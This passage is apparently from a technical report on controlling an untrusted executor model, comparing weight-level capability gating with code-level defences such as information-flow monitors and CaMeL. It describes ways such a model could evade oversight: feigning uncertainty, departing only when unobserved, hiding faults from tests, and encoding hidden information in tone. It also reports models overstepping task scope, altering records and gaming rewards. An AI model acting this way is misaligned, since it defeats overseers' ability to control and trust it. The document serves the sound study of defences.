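e^(−s_full) · L_full + s_full + e^(−s_g) · L_g + s_g

Training also learns a separate number s for each rank. For a fixed loss L, the best s is ln L, which gives that loss a weight of 1/L. If the loss is 2.5 at full rank and 5 at a low rank, the loss weights settle near 0.4 and 0.2, which keeps the weaker low-rank version from dominating training. After this training, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well at reduced ranks as at full rank, except at the lowest ranks.

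Rauba and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on three kinds of puzzle. The table shows its accuracy at full rank, at the lowest rank, and under two methods of choosing a rank. One method uses the same rank for every puzzle, and the other starts at the lowest rank and raises it whenever the model is unsure. For these two methods, the table also gives the average rank, and both the accuracy and average rank are averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

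| Puzzle | Rank 2,048 | Rank 128 | Same rank for all | Rank raised when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the brackets balance? | 99% | 87% | 91% at rank 469 | 90% at rank 240 |
| Is one string longer? | 99% | 96% | 96% at rank 128 | 96% at rank 128 |
| Does a string contain "aba"? | 100% | 76% | 92% at rank 597 | 89% at rank 291 |

As the rank was lowered, accuracy fell first on hard puzzles. Raising the rank only when needed therefore roughly halved the average rank on two of the tasks, but it required running the model more than once on some puzzles. The rank was raised based on the model's own uncertainty. An untrusted model could gain more privilege by appearing unsure, so a trusted controller would need a different signal.

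Setting a single rank for the whole model gives only coarse control. Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that most changes had little effect, but a few hurt performance in particular school and university subjects. They then searched for combinations of up to nine changes, and report suppressing performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with no loss in the other subjects.

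### Whether the ability is gone

Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a lower rank removes an ability or just hides it. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon instead, then trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from the final layer's activations. At ranks of 512 and above, the model refused, but the probe recovered the answer almost as often as the model normally got it right, so the instruction had only filtered the output. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance.

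This is good evidence that a low rank can remove the computation. But at those ranks the model also did badly when asked normally, so the test does not show that a gate can remove one ability from an otherwise capable model. A linear probe on one layer may miss information that a more complex probe would find.

Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated queries cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the rank rises, but elsewhere they warn that adaptive prompting or further training may recover it. The warning is safer to rely on, because the right prompt may still let the remaining components perform the task, even though the removed ones stay missing. Rauba and colleagues also stress that no particular rank corresponds to a particular ability.

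### Combining restrictions

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) gives each matrix its own setting. The paper's main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 adjustable matrices, called coordinates, with ten levels each, which makes 10⁸⁴ configurations. The paper assigns configurations to users, but the billing company could assign one to each behaviour.

The configurations form a lattice, which means that any two have a meet and a join. The meet takes the lower level at each coordinate, so it applies both restrictions, and the join takes the higher level. With three coordinates and levels from 1 to 10, a biology restriction might be (3, 10, 10) and a chemistry restriction (10, 5, 10). Their meet is (3, 5, 10), and their join is (10, 10, 10), the unrestricted model.

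When users share answers, each can pass a question to whoever has the ability to answer it, so the join of their configurations matters. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a forbidden subject to stay unavailable at that join. Three of the four joins they measured were identical to the unrestricted model. A single executor could create a similar problem if it read code under one configuration, drafted under another, and passed information between the two through the transcript.

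If lowering privilege never raises accuracy on a forbidden subject, then security provably composes under the meet, meaning that a further restriction never undoes an earlier one. The meet is at or below both of its parents at every coordinate, so it can't be more accurate on that subject than either parent.

The assumption is false in general. When Vanagas and colleagues lowered single coordinates, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But the proof uses the assumption only to compare a meet with its parents. On held-out questions, no meet lost more than 2.4 points of a parent's suppression, and none of these losses was statistically significant. The guarantee would hold to within 2.4 points if that were a true upper limit, but it is only the largest loss in these tests, and a new combination could lose more.

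### Why usefulness has no such bound

Two restrictions that are harmless alone can ruin a model's accuracy when combined. Suppose a model picks the answer with the highest score, and the right answer leads the next best by 1.0 on every question. If each restriction reduces that lead by 0.6, either one alone leaves a lead of 0.4, and every answer stays correct. Both together reduce the lead to −0.2, and every answer is wrong. Vanagas and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the separate losses in accuracy give no useful bound on the combined loss.

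A milder version occurred in their tests. Of 92 questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, it got three wrong when both applied. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction changed accuracy on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1 points. A company would therefore have to test every combination it plans to use.

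### How much suppression survived new questions

Vanagas and colleagues first split each set of questions in half. They searched for good configurations on one half and measured the results once on the other. The forbidden subjects came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Drop on search questions | Drop on held-out questions | Held-out accuracy |
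|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 65.1% → 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 47.8% → 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 41.6% → 42.6% |

The biology effect halved, the chemistry effect fell by two-thirds and the cybersecurity effect disappeared. In SmolLM2, a chemistry restriction that had lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in the search raised it by 4.1 points on held-out questions. A search through many configurations tends to pick some that did well by chance on the questions it used. The earlier suppression of chemistry in Qwen2.5-0.5B also came from a search, so it may be overstated too.

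A model that still answers 61% of hazardous biology questions has lost very little of its knowledge. None of the restrictions came close to making its subject unavailable, so the finding that security composes is a modest one. Stronger restrictions would damage the model's general ability. Vanagas and colleagues had set a limit of 1.10 times the original perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The cybersecurity restriction already exceeded this limit at 1.12, and the meets ranged from 1.18 to 1.37.

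The small amount of suppression mostly resembled a gate. On a scale from 0% (pure gate) to 100% (pure filter), the held-out results were 13% for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity, where there was no suppression to explain. Vanagas and colleagues also tried to detect filters without looking inside the model, by checking whether suppression weakened when they combined restrictions. This worked very well on the search questions but failed on the held-out ones.

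Neither team tested a model that was trying to keep an ability. The billing company would also struggle to say which ability to remove, since sabotaging a date function takes much the same skill as repairing one.

### Code that fixes which operations may run

Shkolnikov leaves the model as it is and puts a small program, the monitor, between the model and anything it could affect. This monitor enforces as well as observes. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on. From highest to lowest, the levels are SYSTEM (the operator's instruction), USER (the user's request), CONTENT (documents) and WEB (web pages and tool results). The monitor follows five rules:

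- A value that depends on several inputs takes the lowest of their levels.
- A level can rise only through a separate authority token, which text cannot forge.
- An action runs only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed level.
- Every stored value keeps its own label.
- The operation comes from the highest level present.

Suppose the billing controller picks "draft a change" at the SYSTEM level, and the customer's complaint contains "publish the fix at once". The complaint arrives as CONTENT. Nothing that depends on it can be given a higher level than CONTENT, so the complaint cannot authorise a release, however persuasive it is.

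Shkolnikov proved that a lower-level input cannot change the operation or authorise an action in this part of the system. There are finitely many labels, and Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found no counterexample. Extra inputs can only lower a label, so the result extends to longer chains. It holds even if the model's supplier trained the model to evade the defence, because the monitor never bases its decision on the model's behaviour. The proof assumes that the monitor, the labelling and the program that carries out actions all work correctly.

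No such proof covers the text the model writes. To protect that text, the model rewrites each lower-level input as plain facts, then answers from labelled blocks. With Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of planted instructions that the system resisted from 27% to 94%. The share fell to 87% when attackers adapted to the defence, in tests with 30 scenarios for each main type of attacker. In one failure, the system wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters. Each untrusted channel requires an extra call to the model. Quality on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of only one task out of 30.

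A stray haiku is harmless, but in the billing case the executor writes the draft. The proof would stop the draft from triggering its own publication, but the draft could still be unsafe to publish.

The rule about lowest levels also applies to the controller's choices. If the controller reads the executor's summary before picking "publish", its choice depends on low-level text, and the monitor would block the release. Using a test result causes the same problem, because the result depends on the executor's draft. The company would have to decide explicitly, through something like the authority token, that a passing test or a person's approval is enough to allow the release.

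### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the plan from the data. It protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that a model will read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to find Bob's email address in some messages and write to him:

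1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the messages. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts the address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the messages but has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the company's policies.

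A hidden instruction in the messages can't add a step to the program, but it can change the address that the quarantined model returns. The policies are meant to catch the wrong address.

CaMeL assumes that the planner is honest and the data may be hostile, so its separation of the two does not protect against an untrusted planner. In the billing design, the controller or a person would therefore have to write the plan, and the large model would take the quarantined role. It would return a set of edits as a value, and trusted code would apply them to a copy of the software.

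### What a fixed plan costs

As with AgentOrch's business procedures, planning in advance lowers success rates here. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that work with emails, bank accounts and websites. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The adaptation may explain some of the gap.

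*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the plan had to be complete before the data arrived. Sometimes a result showed that another step was needed, but the program could not add one. In other cases, a tool returned data for a different date or machine and the program carried on.

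Those tests had CaMeL's data policies switched off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks, so full protection probably lowers usefulness by more than 13 or 22 points.

The loss tended to be larger for weaker models, so here too a person would probably have to write the plan for a small controller. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data can affect which branch runs but can't create a new one.

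### Where the protection leaks, and what has followed

Protecting each model separately does not protect a system that combines several models. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

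The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. A billing controller would make the same mistake as the coordinator if it pasted the executor's summary into its next instruction.

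Garby and colleagues found gaps within a single agent as well. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition changes it, but not when the condition leaves it unchanged. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is high. Their successor to CaMeL is a small programming language with a machine-checked proof that labels follow information everywhere in a program, apart from explicit exceptions. An agent written in it did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

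*CaMeLoT* adds a check before anything runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path, to test rules about the order of events. The billing company could require that every path to "publish" pass through a successful test of the same draft. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the checker may reject some safe plans. The diagram would stay small with only four behaviours, so this check looks well suited to a controller with a fixed menu.

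Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL-style defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with an additional check by several models. An attack that altered the screen's pixels still bypassed the defence.

### Choosing between weights and code

| | In the weights | In the surrounding code |
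|---|---|---|
| What is certain | missing components stay missing, whatever the prompt | untrusted input cannot add or authorise an operation, if the labels and code are correct |
| What is not | that an ability disappears with them | that the text or edits from a permitted operation are harmless |
| Granularity | broad subjects, with some damage to others | single operations, their inputs and their order |
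| Cost | access to the weights, about 45 GPU-hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and some general ability | extra model calls and, with CaMeL, many uncompleted tasks |

For the billing company, code is the better place to start. It works with a model whose weights the company can't change, and its settings match the menu, since "publish" is an operation and not a subject like chemistry. The company could run the drafting behaviour on a copy of the software with no network connection and no password for the live system. Publishing doesn't need a language model. An ordinary program could release exactly the files that passed the tests, so the executor's only part in the release would be writing them.

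## How a permitted behaviour can do more than was permitted

Even when trusted code controls where the executor works and what gets published, the edits still come from a model the company does not trust. Anything harmful in them can reach customers even if every other part of the system works correctly.

A choice from the menu therefore limits the executor only if five conditions hold:

1. The behaviour does what its name says.
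2. It has no side effects beyond its purpose.
3. The controller's view of the situation does not come from the executor alone.
4. Behaviours that are harmless separately stay harmless in combination.
5. Training gives the executor no reason to influence the controller.

### Two ideals from computer security

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing on. Lampson pointed out that the program can leak data even without access to files or network connections. It can encode a message in the bill it sends for its services, or in how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can measure. He called the second route a covert channel because it was never intended for communication. His solution was to let the customer determine what goes into each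 remaining channel.

The length of a draft is a covert channel in the billing case. If a draft can end after any number of steps from 1 to 60, its length can carry up to log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits to anyone who sees the timing. Trusted code could close the channel by always returning control at step 60, but then every draft would take 60 steps, even one that needed only 37.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a formal definition of separation in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users, G, does not interfere with another, H, if for every sequence of commands w

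what H sees after w = what H sees after w without G's commands

The billing company could require that, while a draft is in progress, customers see the same invoices they would have seen if the executor had done nothing since the draft began. A sealed copy of the software comes close to meeting this requirement.

Non-interference has to end at the release, because a release is meant to change what customers see. The company therefore needs an exception for the files that the release program copies, and neither ideal limits what those files may contain.

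### When the name is wrong

"Draft a change" should mean changing the code to resolve the complaint. A run in which the executor does something else is a departure. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of leading to a departure, the chance of at least one departure over 200 decisions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With three decisions per complaint, the company would reach 200 decisions after about 67 complaints.

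If n runs contain no departures, the true departure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This gives the earlier limit of about 1% after 300 clean runs. The table shows how many clean runs it takes to establish each rate and what that rate would mean in use.

| Departures per decision | Chance of at least one in 200 decisions | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 3,000 |
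| 0.01% | 2% | 30,000 |
| 0.005% | 1% | 60,000 |

Even after 3,000 clean runs, the chance of a departure in the next 200 decisions could still be 18%. Someone also has to check each run thoroughly enough to notice a departure.

The 0.1% limit inferred from 3,000 clean test runs applies only if live work resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of live complaints involve a kind of contract that never came up in testing, and the executor departs from the permitted behaviour in half of them. The overall rate of departures is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit.

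Both calculations fail if the executor chooses when to depart. An executor that departs only when it is sure it is not in a test will produce 3,000 clean runs. Suppose the company thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance it had such an executor and a 95% chance it had one that never departs. The clean runs leave those chances unchanged, because both executors would produce them. The same tests are very good at detecting random faults. An executor that departed at random 1% of the time would have less than a one in a trillion chance of passing all 3,000.

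The 87% figure also assumes that departures are independent. An executor that chooses when to depart could do so only once in 200 decisions, on the release where it would do the most damage. Harm would then be certain, even though the average departure rate would be only 0.5%. The controller's forecasts and the shield's ratings also assume that an option behaves the same way each time, and such an executor would violate that assumption.

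More realistic tests help somewhat, because the executor is more likely to mistake them for live work. The company could, for example, replay real complaints on an exact copy of its system. If the executor mistook one test in 1,000 for live work and departed from the permitted behaviour, 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of exposing it. But an executor that does not need to act soon may not depart until it has very strong evidence that the work is live.

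Another remedy is to narrow the named behaviour until trusted code can check it. "Draft a change" could become "change at most 50 lines in the date module, and nothing else". The code can enforce this limit on every draft, so it catches even rare violations by the executor. Still, 50 lines are enough to introduce a serious error, and some complaints will need changes outside that module.

### Side effects of doing the job

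A behaviour can do what its name describes and still cause damage. For example, the executor might repair the date function by updating a shared library that the tax reports also use. This would correct the invoices but could make the tax reports wrong.

Capable models have caused serious side effects while sticking to their task. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions.

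Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This rate doesn't predict how often the same would happen in billing work, because the task was to break into a network and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.

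The best remedy for the billing company is probably to keep only the intended output. Trusted code takes the permitted files from the executor's sealed copy and discards the rest. If the shared library is not one of the permitted files, the update to it is discarded too.

Changes to the permitted files can still have side effects. A repaired date function may make every invoice slower to produce, or change the due date on contracts that nobody tested. The company could compare thousands of old invoices before and after the change. This would catch many such effects, but only on the kinds of invoice it has kept.

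It also matters whether a side effect is accidental. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "stable" if actions with other aims are unlikely to harm it, and "manipulable" if deliberate actions easily can. The paper compares two ways of protecting a store of code from deletion. Requiring a typed command that names the store prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion, while a secret password protects against both. Precautions that work with an honest but careless executor may similarly fail with one that wants the side effect.

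Stability is hard to prove. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a system is unstable, but any number of good outcomes may only mean that a bad one has not happened yet.

### When the executor reports on itself

The controller cannot respond to a departure or side effect that it does not detect. If the executor's summary is its only source of information about the draft, the executor determines what information the controller receives about it.

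A permitted behaviour can do more than was permitted even when the model has no plan to deceive. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, while its code did badly on separate, better tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. But the reward was much like one a company might use.

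Anthropic has also published case studies of more deliberate behaviour, in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. In some of these cases, the model was pursuing a motive of its own against the user's instructions.

The remedy is evidence from a source the executor does not control. Suppose 10% of drafts would cause a broken release. If the executor's summary recommends every draft, reading it leaves the risk at 10%. Now suppose that somebody else writes the tests, which pass 95% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. The risk for a draft that passes is then

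(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

In the earlier example, publishing was better than calling a person when the risk was below about 3.3%. This draft's risk is below that, so the controller should publish it. But if the executor writes the tests and bad drafts pass as often as good ones, passing the tests leaves the risk at 10%, and the controller should call a person.

Independent tests are less useful if the executor knows them well. The 20% pass rate for bad drafts might come from ordinary mistakes, which occur at random, whether or not the tests cover them. An executor trying to get a bad draft through would put the fault somewhere the tests don't cover. If bad drafts pass more than about 29% of the time, the controller should no longer publish a draft just because it passed.

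The company could keep some tests hidden from the executor. Each result it reports back would reveal a little about the tests, so it would have to replace them from time to time. It could also return only a single pass or fail for the whole set, but an honest executor would find it harder to work out what went wrong.

### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

"Read and summarise" may need access to customer records, since a complaint can depend on the details of one account. "Publish" sends files to all customers. Each behaviour is reasonable to permit, but together they could let one customer's details reach all the others, perhaps in an example that the executor copied into the code.

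Formal guarantees have this problem too. Vanagas and colleagues cite 1988 work by McCullough showing that security properties such as non-interference do not always hold when secure parts are combined. Their tests of restrictions inside a model gave a milder example. In 35 of 180 held-out comparisons, a combination of restrictions suppressed a forbidden subject less than one of its restrictions did alone. These losses were small, but they are a reason to test combinations directly. Vanagas and colleagues also report averages over chosen sets of questions and leave a worst-case guarantee as an open problem.

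Testing every sequence of behaviours quickly becomes impractical. Ten choices from a menu of four give 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Running each one 3,000 times would take about three billion runs, although the rules about when each behaviour may start would exclude many of the sequences.

Cutting the connections between behaviours is more practical. The company could start each behaviour with an empty transcript and have trusted code pass on only what the next one needs. It would then have to examine at most 16 kinds of handover, one for each ordered pair of behaviours, including a behaviour followed by itself.

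How much this helps depends on what a handover may contain. A 500-token summary, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry up to about 8,300 bits, easily enough for a customer's details. A form with five fields, each with ten permitted answers, can carry at most about 17 bits. The form is much safer, but the next behaviour may have to read the code again to recover what the form left out.

Starting each draft with an empty transcript does not isolate it from earlier drafts either, because their code remains in the software. Two changes that each pass inspection may still be harmful together, so the company would have to check the whole release against the last version that people approved, not just the latest change.

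Another approach is to use labels like CaMeL's. Any file the executor wrote after reading customer records would carry the records' label, and trusted code would refuse to publish it. But if most complaints require the executor to read a record, most drafts will carry the label, and the company will have to either approve exceptions constantly or publish very little.

### Reasons to influence the controller

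A badly written summary misleads the controller whether or not the executor gains from it. But training can make misleading summaries much more common by rewarding the executor for what the controller does next.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to find such incentives from a diagram. The arrows in the diagram show how things affect each other, including the agent's action and its reward. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

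Suppose the company fine-tunes the executor and gives it a reward of 1 whenever the controller picks "publish". The executor's summary can affect the controller's opinion of the draft, and therefore the reward, so the company would be training the executor to persuade the controller. The executor could earn more reward by writing better code, but also by describing bad code more convincingly.

### Removing the path

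The simplest remedy is never to train the executor on anything that depends on the controller's choices. If the company needs to train it, a path-specific objective can remove the incentive by leaving one path out of the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end its "delicate" state, Z. They score an action a as follows:

score(a) = reward from a, with Z as it would have been after a default action

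In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still in the way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them.

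For the billing company, Z would be the controller's assessment of the draft. The company would score each draft as if the controller had received a standard, neutral description of it, so a more flattering description would not raise the score.

This requires a way to calculate what the controller's assessment would otherwise have been. That is fairly easy when the controller is a small, frozen model that the company can rerun on a different account of events. It is harder over a long job, because a changed assessment affects which behaviour runs next and everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine these effects without further assumptions, which a simulation can supply.

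Removing a system's incentive to influence others also does not stop it from influencing them. The same researchers simulated a system that recommends articles to users, whose interests shift towards whatever they see. A path-specific objective slowed this shift with no meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. An executor with no incentive to influence the controller could still mislead it, for instance by describing its own work favourably because people in its training data usually did so.

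### Shortening the executor's horizon

MONA, the method after which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues named their paper, changes how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to more total reward, including reward from later steps. MONA strengthens it only for the reward at that step:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens.

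Suppose the executor writes tests and then code. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.6 on average because the tests are hard to pass. Easy tests earn 0.8, and the code then earns 1.0. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is higher (1.8 against 1.5), while MONA favours the thorough tests because it compares only the rewards for the tests themselves (0.9 against 0.8). In the programming experiment described above, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on the separate tests.

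A second experiment is closer to the billing design. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to express nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, the model was about as accurate as it could be without knowing the nationality.

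Farquhar and colleagues then gave the summary to a frozen decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the reward, in place of an overseer's estimate. The model again learned to put nationality into the summary's tone, which affected the decision-maker's choices. An executor can therefore learn to sway even a frozen controller if the executor's reward depends on what the controller decides.

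At the billing company, people should therefore reward a summary for seeming accurate and useful, not for leading to a successful release, and they must be able to recognise a good summary. Under MONA, the executor still has an incentive to impress whoever gives the approval, and it can still use a trick that works within a single step. A 60-step draft rewarded only at the end would count as a single step for this purpose, so the company would need to reward smaller pieces of work that people can evaluate.

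A drawback of MONA is that it discourages excellent strategies as well as harmful ones when the overseer does not understand them. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead.

### What earlier training may have left behind

Even if the company does no training, it may still have a problem, because the executor's developer trained it before the company bought access. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the process that scores its output. They also count a deployed monitor as a grader. A model that learned to please its grader might treat the controller as a grader and try to please it too.

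Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that follows its grader's preferences from one that follows its developers' intentions, because both behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and used them to fine-tune two copies of the same model. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's stated the reverse. If each copy's behaviour shifts towards what its documents said the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

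The team applied this to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

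The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to earn reward. Comparing the two stages is a little harder because the documents focused heavily on honesty and reduced promise-breaking in the early version whether or not the grader rewarded honesty. But the grader's influence also tended to grow during training in a wider set of 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless matters of style. Safety training might reduce this tendency or teach the model which answers graders reward in particular situations.

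Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the habit. In tests designed to bring it out, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

If the company can fine-tune its executor, it could run a similar experiment with two copies. One would learn that the controller prefers short drafts and the company prefers long ones, and the other would learn the opposite. If both copies followed the controller's supposed preference, the executor would be a poor choice for this design, because it would probably write its summaries to suit the controller too. If the copies' drafts differed little in length, that would be reassuring about draft length, but the executor might still try to please the controller in other kinds of work.

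## Whether a weaker model can judge what a stronger one offers

Even an executor with no incentive to influence the controller may produce work that the controller can't judge. The billing controller couldn't have found the date bug, but it has to decide whether the executor's repair is ready for customers. How much this matters depends on the job people give the weaker model.

### Labelling, scoring and choosing

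A weak model can help oversee a strong one by labelling examples for its training, scoring its finished work, or choosing what it does next.

To label an example, the weak model has to produce an answer itself. Some of its answers will be wrong, but scattered mistakes do limited damage because the strong model learns from thousands of examples.

To score finished work, the weak model only has to check an existing answer, which is easier than producing one when the answer can be tested directly. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, printing one invoice dated 29 February shows whether a draft fixes the complaint. Checking is much harder when it means ruling something out. To establish that the draft harms no customer, the company would have to consider every invoice the code can produce, and a well-hidden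 fault may be harder to find than the original bug was to repair.

Criticising an answer may be easier than scoring it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. This method improved the strong model's performance, but it relies on the strong model to act on the good comments and ignore the bad ones.

To choose the next behaviour, the controller must predict where each option leads. Most of the billing controller's choices are easy. For example, it can send an untested draft to the tests without knowing anything about date functions. But to choose "publish" well, it has to score the draft, and this is the choice where a mistake does the most harm. Small orchestrators have delegated successfully to stronger models, but those models were cooperative.

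A controller's bad choice takes effect immediately, with no later training to average it out. Most research on weak overseers is about labelling, so it is only indirect evidence about controllers.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labelling at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiment had three steps:

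1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers to new questions, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This gives the ceiling.

When a student does better than its teacher, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

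PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as good as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, later ran the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The teachers averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The students therefore recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of about 0.46.

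Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Their results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Typical PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

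A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. Of the three tasks, predicting these preferences is closest to a controller's job of deciding whether work is good enough, and it had the worst results.

Burns and colleagues greatly improved the language results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This method lets the student overrule its teacher, which is reasonable when the student is honest and knows more. With an untrusted student, people could not easily tell whether it was correcting the teacher or refusing to learn what they wanted.

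They also warn that the experiment may understate how hard the problem will be. The student models were pretrained on a great deal of human text, which included human-level answers to tasks like these. No such examples exist for abilities that no person has. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and could learn to do that instead of giving the best answer.

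### When the student copies its teacher

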